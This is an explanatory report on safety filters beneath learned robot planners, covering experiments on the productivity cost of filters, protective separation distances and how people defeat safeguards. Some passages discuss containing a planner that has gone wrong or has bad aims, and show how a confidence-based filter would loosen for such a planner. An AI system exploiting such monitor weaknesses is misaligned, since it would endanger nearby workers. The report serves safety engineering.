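DJI's no-fly block was a filter on human pilots, and their complaints gave a rough idea of how much it hindered them. With robots run by learned models, researchers can measure a filter's effect by running the same robot with and without it. Their results range from an increase in completed tasks to the loss of almost all of them. This matters because people have little reason to want a weaker filter if the current one barely hinders the robot.

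### Two filters for the same robot

A planner that works properly usually slows the robot when someone approaches, so engineers can tune its filter to catch only occasional errors. If the filter must also contain a planner that has gone wrong, they have to assume the worst command the robot's limits permit, the largest plausible sensor error and a person walking straight at the robot.

Suppose the sensors show a person one metre away, and the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and must stop with 0.2 m to spare. This example also includes a delay of 0.1 seconds before the filter can act, which the simple braking rule leaves out. Each row of the table changes one assumption from the row above.

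| Assumption | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| Planner holds its speed, sensor overstates the distance by 2 cm, person stands still | 1.58 m/s |
| Planner accelerates at 2 m/s² until the filter acts | 1.39 m/s |
| Sensor overstates the distance by 10 cm | 1.30 m/s |
| Person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | 0.33 m/s |

In the last row, the permitted speed v is the one that uses up the whole metre:

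(0.1v + 0.01) + (v + 0.2)²/4 + 1.6 × [0.1 + (v + 0.2)/2] + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1

The first bracket is the distance the robot covers during the delay, while it speeds up by 0.2 m/s. The other terms are the robot's braking distance, the distance the person walks before the robot stops, the sensor error and the margin.

The strict filter permits about a fifth of the speed that the lenient one does. Allowing for the planner's worst command explains little of the difference, because a filter that acts within a tenth of a second gives a bad command little time to do harm. The last row also reflects distrust of the planner, since engineers can leave out the person's walking only if they trust the planner to detect the person and slow down. At three metres the strict filter permits about half the lenient filter's speed (1.67 against 3.14 m/s), so it reduces speed proportionally most where people work close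 to the robot.

### How researchers measure the cost

Most experiments report task success, the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the job within a time limit. Many also report completion time, how often the filter intervened and how often the robot collided with something. A robot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Some tests count an attempt as a success even if the robot knocks over a carton before putting the bowl where it belongs. Others count only safe success, in which the robot finishes the job without a collision or other violation.

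A count of interventions does not show how many were needed, because that depends on what would have happened without the filter. This is easiest to find out in simulation. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures conservatism as the share of safe actions that a filter blocks. In its simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze with an extra block in a random place. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

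Their filter scores the danger of every proposed action and brakes if the score is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using unsafe actions kept out of training, so that only a chosen share of such actions would get through. They compared filters with different inputs. One received the exact positions of the ball and the block. Another received the planner's internal representation, the 192 numbers into which its model compresses the camera images and the ball's motion. A third had its own image-processing network, trained only to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

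| Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked: exact positions | Safe actions blocked: planner's representation | Safe actions blocked: separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 26% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 60% | 67% | 28% |

With exact positions, tightening the filter so that it misses 0.2% of unsafe actions instead of 2% blocks another 34% of safe actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the planner proposes unsafe actions. The tighter setting looks absurd for a good planner that proposes one unsafe action in 10,000, because in a million actions it would stop about two more unsafe ones and block about 341,000 more safe ones. It may be reasonable if the planner has gone wrong and half its actions are unsafe. In a million actions, it would then stop 9,000 more unsafe ones and block 170,500 more safe ones, or 19 for each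 unsafe action stopped.

The experiment also supports keeping the filter separate from the planner. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter that used the planner's representation never distinguished the two scenes, because the planner's model had discarded the block. The filter with its own network distinguished them in 86% of pairs. At the 2% setting, the first filter let through about 2% of all unsafe actions, as intended, but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block.

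The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals without a filter. With each filter set to let through 2% of unsafe actions, it reached 72% with the separate network and 39% with the filter that read the planner's own representation. Filters with the same nominal strictness can therefore leave the planner's success rate unchanged or cut it almost in half, depending on what they can detect. These results come from one simulated maze. The 2% also applies only to unsafe actions like the random pushes used to set the threshold. A misbehaving planner might favour actions that the filter misjudges, and the share let through would then be higher.

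### Robot arms with and without a filter

Many of the newest experiments involve vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a safety filter called AEGIS to π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. A separate vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, depth cameras locate it, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. A control barrier function then keeps the robot's hand outside the ellipsoid. To test AEGIS, the researchers built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 16 household tasks with obstacles placed either near the target or across the arm's path, and ran 1,600 trials.

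*Intervention-Robust VLA* used the same kind of filter on a real Franka arm, with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every run. The arm ran either π0.5 or Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, and each figure comes from 20 attempts.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested a filter that makes worst-case assumptions close to those in the numerical example. It allows for sensor delay, the largest measurement error and the fastest movement a person could make. It slows or stops the arm on the path the model has chosen instead of pushing the arm aside. The tasks were sorting blocks while a person took some of them, taking blocks from a moving hand, and feeding, for which the researchers measured success with a printed face. They ran each setting 30 times.

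| Test | Safe runs without → with filter | Task success without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, all tasks | 17% → 69% | 58% → 68% |
| Hu and colleagues, longest tasks | 17% → 60% | 54% → 46% |
| *Intervention-Robust VLA*, π0.5, sponge into basket | 0% → 100% | 30% → 5% |
| *Intervention-Robust VLA*, π0.5, closing a drawer | 0% → 100% | 45% → 5% |
| *Intervention-Robust VLA*, GR00T, sponge into basket | 0% → 100% | 35% → 40% |
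| *Intervention-Robust VLA*, GR00T, closing a drawer | 0% → 100% | 70% → 40% |
| Römer and colleagues, average | 0% → 100% | 79% → 80% |

On SafeLIBERO the filter raised average success by almost ten percentage points, which suggests that safety does not always reduce output. Without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the target object. The filter also made runs slightly shorter on average. Most of the remaining collisions happened because the perception software misidentified the obstacle or got its position wrong, or because a part of the arm that the filter did not cover hit something. The longest tasks went worse because the filter's detours took the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training, such as high above the table.

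The same problem was much worse on the real arm. The researchers had trained its models on demonstrations in which nothing blocked the path, so the filter pushed them into unfamiliar positions every time. With more varied demonstrations, success under the filter rose to between 65% and 90%, which suggests that training explains most of the loss. The samples are so small that the rise from 35% to 40% represents one more successful run, but π0.5 fell from 15 successes in 40 attempts to two.

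Whether this counts as a cost depends on the measure. The unfiltered arm collided in every run, so its safe success was zero, and by that standard the filter helped everywhere. A manager might accept that standard if the obstacle were a person's arm, but not if it were an empty cardboard box, because the robot closed the drawer almost half the time without the filter and hardly ever does with it.

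Römer and colleagues found that their strict filter did not lower the robot's success rate. Without it, the robot broke its safety constraint 56% of the time, meaning it could have reached the person at an unsafe speed, not that it hit anyone. On the sorting task, a barrier-function filter that steered the arm away from the person succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 80% for the filter that braked the arm on its path.

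Braking still takes time. Sorting took an average of 32.6 seconds beside a person and 21.7 seconds with nobody there, though some of that gap came from an easier layout of the blocks in the second case. Preparing a robot for filtering may also lower its success rate. In simulation, success fell from 91% to 70% when the researchers replaced the arm's usual controller with one that could brake on its path, and it stayed near 70% whether or not the braking was on.

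### Walking robots and a racing car

For legged robots, the filter has to prevent falls as well as collisions, and some researchers train it against an opponent. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a contest in which one program tries to make the robot fail while another learns to keep it safe. The resulting filter simulates the opponent's worst action before it lets a command through. In *MAGICS* (2024), which introduced the training method, people tugged a four-legged Unitree Go-2 from different angles, and the new safety policy resisted falling better than an earlier one. This shows that worst-case training helps a robot withstand strong tugs, but the test does not measure how much the policy hinders ordinary work.

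A filter can even make a legged robot more capable. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a robot of the same family had to cross a 25 cm gap with a simple walking policy. The filter changed the policy's actions so that a safe jump, a safe landing and continued balance all remained possible. The robot succeeded significantly more often with the filter than with either of two alternatives. With one of these, it often reached the far side but could fall on landing.

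On humanoids, how much a strict filter hinders the robot depends largely on how well the filter's model matches it. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for the Unitree G1 that adjusts the speed and direction sent to the robot's learned walking controller. Yang, Werner and colleagues used about six minutes of recorded walking to estimate how far the robot strays from its commands. With a conventional filter that ignored these errors, the robot either hit the obstacle or, when the filter was tuned cautiously, took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With the new filter, it passed the obstacle without contact.

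SHIELD's user chooses an acceptable level of risk. In simulation, a higher setting let the robot travel further and caused more violations, though fewer than the setting allowed. The setting covers only ten control steps, which lasted a tenth of a second in the simulation. For a longer period, the guaranteed limit is the sum of the limits for each interval. At a setting of 1%, that sum reaches 100% after ten seconds, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The real risk was far lower, but a site manager who read 1% as the chance of an accident per shift would be badly mistaken.

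*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* gives the clearest comparison of a strict and a permissive filter, using simulated racing cars. The filters differed only in γ, which here sets the share of the remaining safe clearance that the car may use up in one control step. The strict filter allowed 8% and the permissive one 55%. Without a filter, the learned driver crashed in 45 of 60 laps. It never crashed with either filter, and a lap took 31.4 seconds with the strict one and 30.4 with the permissive one. In a further test with 43% less grip and the same filter settings, the car crashed ten times in 60 laps with the permissive filter and never with the strict one.

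The strict filter therefore added about 3% to the car's time while its assumptions held, and it kept the car on the track once they failed. The researchers propose varying γ while the car drives, loosening the filter when the driver's confidence is high. This matched the strict filter's safety and was slightly faster than the permissive one.

The idea depends on a stated assumption that the learned driver is more likely to act unsafely when its confidence is low. That is plausible for ordinary errors but not for a planner that someone has manipulated or whose aims are wrong. The confidence monitor measured only how familiar the sensor readings looked, so a planner with bad aims would get the loosest filter setting in a familiar warehouse.

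### From factory guards to filter settings

In all these experiments the researchers chose the settings, and nobody with a production target could change them. The experiments measure the incentive to loosen a filter, not whether people do so. The forecast that sites will loosen strict filters is based on an analogy with machine guards and the other cases rather than a finding about robots.

In the German surveys, people often defeated safeguards that slowed a task or made it impossible. Strict filters sometimes do the same to a robot's tasks, so people who can change them will probably loosen them. Even a small slowdown may be enough to prompt this. If a strict filter slowed a robot's work by the same proportion as the racing car's laps, the permissive setting would save about 14 minutes in a 7.5-hour shift. The operators in the 2006 study took an average of 12 minutes to defeat a safeguard,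 and changing a number in a filter's settings could take much less.

Given the same experiments, the analogy with machine safety devices predicts loosening at some sites and very little at others. People have a reason to keep a filter that stops an arm from knocking things over, as in SafeLIBERO. But when a filter cuts the rate at which an arm closes a drawer from 45% of attempts to 5%, the arm's users are in the same position as the mould-maker who could not do the job with the door shut.

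#### Where the analogy is weak

A safety filter is software inside a controller, with no door switch to bridge, so it leaves little room for the improvised fixes common in the German workshops. People could still interfere with the sensors, as some Tesla owners did with the cabin camera.

Some of the old motives for defeating safety devices also no longer apply. Machine operators often wanted a better view of the work, but a robot does not need a person to lean in and watch. Complaints about speed and unfinished tasks remain, and these were already the most common.

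The maker can also lock the settings, and the controller can log every change with its date, who made it and the old value. A workshop can defeat a lathe's interlock without leaving such a record. But anyone with the key can still change locked settings, as can anyone with a cobot's access code, and a log helps only if somebody reads it.

Changing a filter can sometimes make a robot safer. A lathe door should be shut while the spindle turns at full speed, but the right margin for a robot can depend on what it carries. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) reports that margins chosen for one load may need retuning for another. In a task moving soft objects, *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) found that a filter trained in advance and then left fixed cut the share of safe runs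 from 57.8% to 18.2%, while a version that kept adapting raised it to 80.2%. A ban on all changes could therefore make some robots more dangerous. But because filters sometimes need retuning, anyone who wants a looser limit also has a legitimate-sounding reason to open the settings.

#### Where it may be stronger

As with a cobot, changing one setting is easy and leaves the robot looking the same. A site that raised the racing car's γ from 8% to 55% would have seen faster laps and no crashes as long as the grip held. By the rule of three, 60 clean laps are compatible with a crash rate of up to 5% per lap, and that bound applies only to a dry track.

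A changed setting is also quick to copy. Defeating the interlocks on 100 lathes would take 20 hours at 12 minutes each, while one file could change the setting on 100 robots. A setting that worked well at one site could reach the others with a reputation for causing no trouble.

The person who loosens a filter may not be the one at risk. A lathe operator who opens the door puts their own hands near the tool, but a production manager who cuts a robot's safety margin from an office endangers the people on the floor and may never have to work beside the robot.

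The pressure to loosen a safety filter could be greatest when the filter is most needed. When a planner starts to go wrong, the filter has to block more of its commands, so the robot stops more often. Unless someone examines the blocked commands, staff may mistake the extra stops for nuisance stops and reduce the safety margin to get the robot moving again. A lathe's interlock does not have this problem, because it does not stop the machine more often as the danger grows.

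The analogy predicts the direction of change better than its frequency. The German estimates of defeated safeguards and machines describe doors and switches that anyone on the shop floor could reach, so they are a poor guide to how many robots would end up with weakened filters. A maker that receives data from its robots could test the forecast by recording how often the filter interrupted harmless work at each site and how far its settings changed in the following year. If the analogy holds, the settings should loosen most where the interruptions were most frequent.

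## Safeguards that keep robots productive

If people loosen a robot's safety filter most where it interrupts harmless work most often, a filter that interrupts less should stay strict for longer. German safety professionals took a similar view of machine guards, ranking "intelligent" safeguards above every other remedy for defeat. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 75% of German robot integrators reported that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. They most often named ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, which sets out how far a moving robot must stay from a person.

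### The protective distance

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it. Sensors outside the robot, such as a laser scanner mounted near the floor, track the nearest person. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a scheme in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is in an outer green area, slows when they enter a yellow one and stops when they enter a red one. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the robot's speed rises linearly from zero at the inner boundary to full speed at the outer one. More elaborate rules exist, but a safety assessor can easily follow this one during acceptance testing.

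The red area has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person arrives. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum, the protective separation distance S, as

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₚ + Zᵣ

The first term is the distance the person walks, at speed vₕ, during the robot's reaction time Tᵣ and its stopping time Tₛ. The second is the distance the robot travels towards the person, at speed vᵣ, before it starts to brake, and Sₛ is the distance it covers while braking. The intrusion distance C allows for how far a part of the body, such as an outstretched hand, can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Zₚ and Zᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If nobody measures the person's speed, vₕ is 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

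Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 m. Suppose also that the last three terms add up to 0.2 m. At 2 m/s with the same brakes, the robot needs twice the time and four times the distance to stop.

| Term | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walk, vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, vᵣTᵣ | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
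| Robot's braking distance, Sₛ | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Allowances, C + Zₚ + Zᵣ | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance, S | 1.09 m | 2.12 m |

A fixed zone has to be large enough for the robot's fastest movement, so it would stop this robot whenever someone came within 2.12 m, even if the arm was moving slowly or away from them. *Dynamic Safety System for Safe Collaboration with Industrial Robots* notes that such monitoring can reduce capacity, because robots either run slowly all the time or stop for longer than they need to. An adjusting zone changes size with the robot's current speed. With someone 1.5 m away, this robot could keep moving at up to 1.43 m/s. At 1 m/s, the circle of floor that had to stay clear would shrink from 14.1 m² to 3.7 m².

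At 1 m/s, the person's walking makes up almost 60% of the distance, and how far they walk depends on how long the robot takes to stop. Better brakes therefore shorten both the robot's travel and the person's.

The calculated distance depends on inputs that someone has to choose. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed a person moving at 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. The same assumption here would cut the distance from 1.09 m to 0.77 m. For a UR10e, a common cobot, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculated only 0.236 m before sensor allowances, using a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 cm. But a robot that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm, so it could not reach that speed and still meet both stopping limits. *Safe physical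 HRI* (2019) put its robot's reaction time at 0.1 seconds and its stopping time at 0.43 seconds, which gives 0.85 m for the person's walk alone.

### Gains in simulations, laboratories and factories

Scalera, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration*, simulated an arm beside a person who kept walking round it and into its reach. The arm's task took 10 seconds without interruptions. The fixed zones were based on a worst-case stopping time of 0.4 seconds. The adjusting zones were based on the quickest stop the motors could manage from the arm's current position and speed, which averaged about 0.1 seconds. They ran each version 100 times.

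| Average per task | Fixed zones | Adjusting zones |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the zones | 1.58 m | About 0.3 m |
| Time to finish | 29.2 s | 12.1 s |
| Share of time the robot stood still | 60.6% | 8.0% |
| Number of stops | 3 | 5.9 |

The adjusting zones produced more stops, but shorter ones. The fixed zones were so large that the arm could move only while the person was on the far side of their path.

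Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, then compared the methods on a real arm. Twenty-seven volunteers walked along a path taped to the laboratory floor. The arm finished in 60.7% less time with adjusting zones than with fixed ones, and in 53.0% less with a simpler version that took its stopping time from a short list. Few factories could expect savings that large, because the volunteers kept walking into the robot's space and had been told not to react to it. If a worker approaches only once every ten minutes, even a fixed zone causes little delay.

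The factory trial by Bajrami and colleagues produced a smaller gain. They put a camera in two working cells at two companies and recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. In both cells, people mostly stayed in a small area in front of the workpiece. For each zone that satisfied the safety formula, software counted the stops the recorded traffic would have caused, then recommended the zone with the smallest total loss from stops and slow running. In one cell this cut the protective distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. However, the trial had no comparison cell, and the companies' non-disclosure agreements kept most of the data private.

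A larger zone can be more productive than a smaller one when few people pass the robot. Suppose the 2.12 m zone allows a 10-second cycle and the 1.09 m zone, which limits the robot to 1 m/s, a 12-second one. Each stop loses 10 seconds of production, and passers-by enter the large zone six times as often as the small one. Beside a quiet aisle, with 30 intrusions an hour into the large zone, the robot makes 330 parts an hour with the large zone and 296 with the small one. Beside a busy aisle, with 90 intrusions, it makes 270 with the large zone and about 288 with the small one. The integrator does not know the traffic when installing the cell, which is why Bajrami and colleagues measured it.

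Software can also reduce slowdowns without changing the safety zone. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a program chose the robot's next packaging task so that safety slowdowns affected it less. The robot's time per task was 17% to 25% shorter than when tasks were chosen at random. A factory would seldom choose at random, so the gain over a sensible fixed order would probably be smaller. But the safety limit stays the same, so nobody has to approve a looser one.

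### Filters that wait and filters that adapt

Engineers can apply the same ideas to a safety filter beneath a learned planner. A least-restrictive filter does not intervene until the last moment when the robot can still stop safely. At each control step, it calculates the position and speed the robot would have after carrying out the next command. If the robot could still brake to a safe stop from there, the filter allows the command. Otherwise it brakes immediately, which is safe because the check at the previous step confirmed that the robot could stop from its current state.

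The robot in the earlier example brakes at 2 m/s² and must stop 0.2 m from a person. If it approaches at a steady 1 m/s, a least-restrictive filter starts to brake 0.45 m from the person. A control barrier filter starts to slow the robot at 0.70 m if γ is 4 per second, and at 1.45 m if γ is 1 per second. If the planner was going to stop the robot 0.8 m from the person anyway, only the filter with γ at 1 per second would interfere.

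The adjusting zones of Scalera and colleagues work in the least-restrictive way, since the arm follows its planned path until it has to begin stopping. The drawback is that a stop begun this late needs the full expected braking. If the brakes manage only 1.6 m/s² instead of 2, the robot in the example stops 14 cm from the person instead of 20 cm, and at 1 m/s² it hits them. The 2022 simulations assumed an accurate model of the arm. However, if the controller could not calculate a stop within its reaction time of 5 milliseconds, it used the worst-case stopping time of 0.4 seconds, which made the zone larger.

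An adaptive filter changes its margin according to measured conditions. Suppose a distance sensor is usually accurate to 3 cm but only to 10 cm in dusty air, and the filter keeps a margin of three times the error. A fixed margin would have to be 0.30 m all year. An adaptive margin could fall to 0.09 m on clean days, which raises the permitted speed half a metre from a person from 0.89 to 1.28 m/s, and would widen automatically on dusty days. The site gets most of the speed that a manager would gain by permanently cutting the margin.

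This works only if the measurement is accurate and independent of the planner. The racing-car filter did not meet this condition because it loosened when its learned driver was confident. *PRO-MIND* (2024) proposes adapting a robot's distance to the worker's measured attention, which is independent of the planner but hard to measure, as Autopilot's steering-wheel sensor showed. People can also loosen adaptive filters in ways that are hard to spot. If someone enters too small a sensor error, the margin shrinks everywhere, but the settings still show it as three times the error. A fixed minimum margin would limit the damage.

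### Safe modes for setup and fault-finding

Safety zones don't help a technician who has to stand beside a moving arm to find out why it drops parts. People in the German surveys defeated safeguards most often for this kind of work. It needs its own operating mode, which protects the technician by means other than distance.

The usual protection, as on the imaginary lathe, is a hold-to-run control, which lets the machine move only while someone presses it. An enabling switch permits movement while the person holds it in its middle position, but doesn't start the movement. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the machine, because a frightened person may do either. The mode also limits speed to give the person time to react. If it takes half a second to notice a problem and let go, a robot at 250 mm/s moves 12.5 cm in that time, and one at 1 m/s moves half a metre.

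A hold-to-run mode ends when the person lets go of the control, so nobody can forget to switch it off. Someone could still deliberately keep an ordinary hold-to-run control pressed. A three-position switch makes this harder because pressing it all the way in stops the machine.

The mode must also allow the work. The mould-finishers' setup mode was too slow for their cutter, and a robot's designer could make the same mistake by fixing a speed so low that the fault being investigated, such as a dropped part, never occurs.

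A learned planner may choose a different movement each time, so a technician holding the switch would not know what they were permitting. One solution is to disconnect the planner and replay the recorded movement that went wrong. Another is to display each step the planner proposes and wait for approval. Both take more engineering than a reduced-speed setting, but without them a technician may prefer to switch the filter off and watch the robot at full speed.

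### Whether less hindrance means less defeat

The best counts of how often people turn off safety systems come from cars. IIHS researchers have checked which systems were on in cars that owners brought to dealerships for servicing. Many of the cars had a lane system, which warns a driver who drifts out of the lane or steers the car back. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reported that nearly half of these systems were off, and that drivers often found them annoying. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reported that far fewer were off.

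| | 2017 report | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Cars checked | 983 | Nearly 2,400 |
| Lane system on | 51% | 87% |
| Front crash prevention on | 93% | 96% |

Carmakers had meanwhile made lane systems less annoying. More systems vibrated the seat or steering wheel instead of beeping, and systems that only warn had almost disappeared. But carmakers had also made them harder to switch off. In slightly more than half of the newer sample, drivers had to use a settings menu instead of a button, compared with only one model in the earlier sample. Growing familiarity may also have helped, and the two samples covered different manufacturers.

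Among systems that only warn, 54% of those with vibrations were on in the 2017 figures, against 46% of those with sounds. The lane system of Volvo's XC90, which drivers could switch off only through several menu steps, was on in 86% of cars. This suggests that making a system less annoying has a modest effect on whether drivers leave it on, and making it harder to switch off has a larger one. But the XC90 is only one model, and its system steered the car instead of just beeping.

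Speed warnings show a much larger difference. In the 2024 count, 71% of visual warnings were on, but only 14% of audible ones were. Drivers can easily miss a visual warning, as IIHS acknowledged. But at those rates, an audible warning would have to prevent about five times as much speeding in each car where it was on to do as much good overall. IIHS suggested a compromise in which a visual warning becomes audible or tactile only if the driver doesn't slow down. Similarly, a robot could slow slightly and early, and stop only if the person keeps approaching.

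Switching safety systems off also seems to reduce their benefit. IIHS researchers found that lane departure warning cut relevant crashes by 11%, less than earlier studies had found, and estimated that the difference would have disappeared if drivers had always kept it on.

These drivers broke no rule, however, since the carmakers provided the off switch. The counts cover only permitted opting out, and annoyance may affect that differently from defeat that could get someone fired. A direct factory test would count defeated safeguards on the same machines before and after the firm fitted something less obstructive. The trials of adjusting zones measured time and output, not defeat. The 2006 German study gives indirect evidence for and against the theory. Many of the machines with defeated safeguards provided no safe way to do the work, but a good number did, so a better option does not always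 prevent defeat.

Despite the productivity gain, Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit any companies beyond the first two. Even those two were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance, because any change required a new risk assessment. In a study of integrators that the paper cites, only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a working cell with data. Firms may therefore leave an approved limit alone when they can change it only through an open and laborious process. This may help keep strict limits in place, but it also hinders the careful retuning that would make them bearable. The researchers concluded that the best time to choose a productive zone is before the cell goes into operation.

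### Perception failures, certification and the demand for more speed

Safeguards that hinder a robot less usually leave a smaller margin for unanticipated faults. With a fixed zone of 2.12 m, a robot moving at only 1 m/s has about a metre to spare, which is enough to cover a 0.4-second lapse in which the sensors lose sight of an approaching person. A zone that adjusts to the robot's speed shrinks to 1.09 m and has no spare distance, so the same lapse can end in a collision.

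Bajrami and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the certified laser scanner in control. Their camera only produced a recommendation, which a safety engineer reviewed, so a camera error could lead to a poor recommendation but could not disable the scanner. The companies would not otherwise have allowed the camera into a working cell. The drawback is that the zone changes only once. Adapting it while the robot works would require a safety-rated camera system, which the researchers expect to be considerably harder to achieve.

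One reason is how much an assessor has to check. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe the monitoring as the task of intelligent observer systems outside the robot, so everything between the sensor and the brakes becomes part of the safeguard. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a test protocol from a European project on robot safety, covers data processing and the control system's decisions as well as the sensors. Testers film selected dangerous situations with a high-speed camera to see whether the system prevents a collision. A door switch has far fewer ways to fail. Testing selected situations also gives less assurance about software that has learned to recognise people from examples.

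One commercial attempt to close this gap was FreeMove, from the American company Veo Robotics, which used several 3D cameras to let ordinary industrial robots, rather than specially designed cobots, work near people, according to Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*. Crowe (2024), in *Symbotic acquires Veo Robotics for $8.7M*, reported that Symbotic, a maker of warehouse automation, had bought substantially all of Veo's assets. The former Veo team joined Symbotic, whose chief executive, Rick Cohen, said the system would improve productivity and safety for its customers, according to Food Logistics' *Symbotic Acquires Veo Robotics to Enhance Efficiency and Safety Innovation*. It is unclear whether other factories can still buy FreeMove. The sale points to a practical risk for a factory that builds its safety case around one supplier's software, which is much harder to replace than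 a laser scanner. It does not show that the technology failed, since small companies get bought for many reasons.

Cost matters most in small firms, which also had the highest estimated rate of defeat in the newer German survey. Suppose a camera system costs €30,000 and a cell produces value worth €100 an hour. A 9% gain is worth €9 an hour, so the system pays for itself in about 3,300 hours, which is 20 months on a single shift or less than seven months on three. The financial case for a better safeguard is therefore strongest in firms that run their robots around the clock.

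Finally, people may respond to a faster robot by wanting a still faster one. Rasmussen's point that people adapt to wider margins applies here, because last year's 9% gain becomes this year's production target. In simulations by Scalera and colleagues, removing a safeguard with fixed zones would save about 19 seconds per task, so someone who spent 12 minutes defeating it would recover the time after 38 tasks. With adjusting zones, the saving falls to about two seconds and recovering the time takes about 350 tasks, which at 10 seconds each is still only an hour's work. The person in these simulations never left the robot alone, so the saving would be smaller in most real workplaces. Even so, people at a site that sets its output target at the speed of an unguarded robot will keep finding the safeguard too slow, however little it interferes.

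## Rules and locks against tampering

Even a well-designed safeguard usually slows work somewhat, so people often still have a reason to defeat it. The EU's Machinery Regulation therefore requires manufacturers to make defeating safeguards difficult as well as unattractive, and ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks, explains how. Most of these measures restrain the people who use a machine and do little when the manufacturer itself loosens a limit.

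### Motive first, obstacles second

*ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from the British interlock maker Fortress Safety, describes a four-step procedure, and the 2024 edition of the standard keeps the same order. The designer installs the interlock according to basic rules on mounting and fastening, then uses the incentive matrix to help judge whether anyone would foreseeably want to defeat it. If so, the designer tries to remove the reason, for example by adding a special mode for setting up or fault-finding. The standard requires additional obstacles only if a reason remains.

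The German accident insurers are less willing to rely on removing the incentive to tamper. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers that first appeared in German in 2019, warns that people may defeat a safeguard even when they gain little, if it takes little time or material. It recommends that designers make defeat harder from the start. That is sensible, because a designer can misjudge the incentive. The designer of the mould-finishers' machining centre, for example, may have believed that its slow setup mode had removed the incentive to tamper.

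### What each obstacle stops

An interlock on a door usually consists of a switch on the frame and an actuator on the door, which signals to the switch that the door is shut. A common way to defeat the interlock is to give the switch a substitute for the actuator. A coded actuator makes this harder, because the switch responds only to the right code. ISO classes coding as low-level with up to nine possible codes, medium-level with 10 to 1,000, and high-level with more than 1,000.

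Suppose a plant has 50 interlocked doors with randomly assigned codes. With nine possible codes, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of the other 49 actuators fits a given door. With 1,000, the chance is about 5%. High-level coding therefore usually prevents people from borrowing an actuator from another machine, but they can still move the door's own actuator or use an official spare. DGUV tells manufacturers never to deliver a machine with spare actuators.

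Permanent fastening keeps the actuator on the door, but DGUV reports that machine manufacturers usually don't use the single-use screws that come with the switch. *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from the German safety equipment maker Pilz, adds that for separate switches with low or medium coding, the installer must also mount them out of reach or out of sight, or the control system must check the actuator's identity. Concealed mounting stops a quick improvised bypass, but a maintenance technician with tools and an hour can still reach the switch.

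None of this helps if someone bridges the switch so that the control system always receives the signal for a closed door. The control system then has to detect that the signal is implausible. According to the British trade magazine SHP, the standard suggests monitoring by cyclic testing. For example, if an operator must open a lathe's door to remove each finished part, the control system can block the next cycle unless the signal has changed since the last one. This check doesn't work on a machine with automatic loading, because its door may properly stay shut all day. Its control system could require a test opening every shift, which would limit an undetected bridge to one shift but add another interruption.

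The 2024 edition also covers trapped-key systems, which use keys to enforce a sequence. The key that opens the door comes free only once the machine is off, and the machine cannot restart until the key is back in place. Fortress Safety's *Main changes in the ISO 14119 standard for interlocking devices* (2025) warns about duplicate keys, and the standard treats uncontrolled spare and master keys as readily available means of defeat. An access code that many workers know has the same weakness.

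Fortress Safety argues that when designers concentrate on making defeat harder, the problem "just moves elsewhere". The company sells these obstacles and has little reason to play down their value, so its remark deserves some weight. It also fits the evidence from Germany, where people had defeated many fixed guards as well as interlocks. Obstacles still help, though, because fewer people will be tempted to defeat a device if doing so takes two hours instead of 12 minutes.

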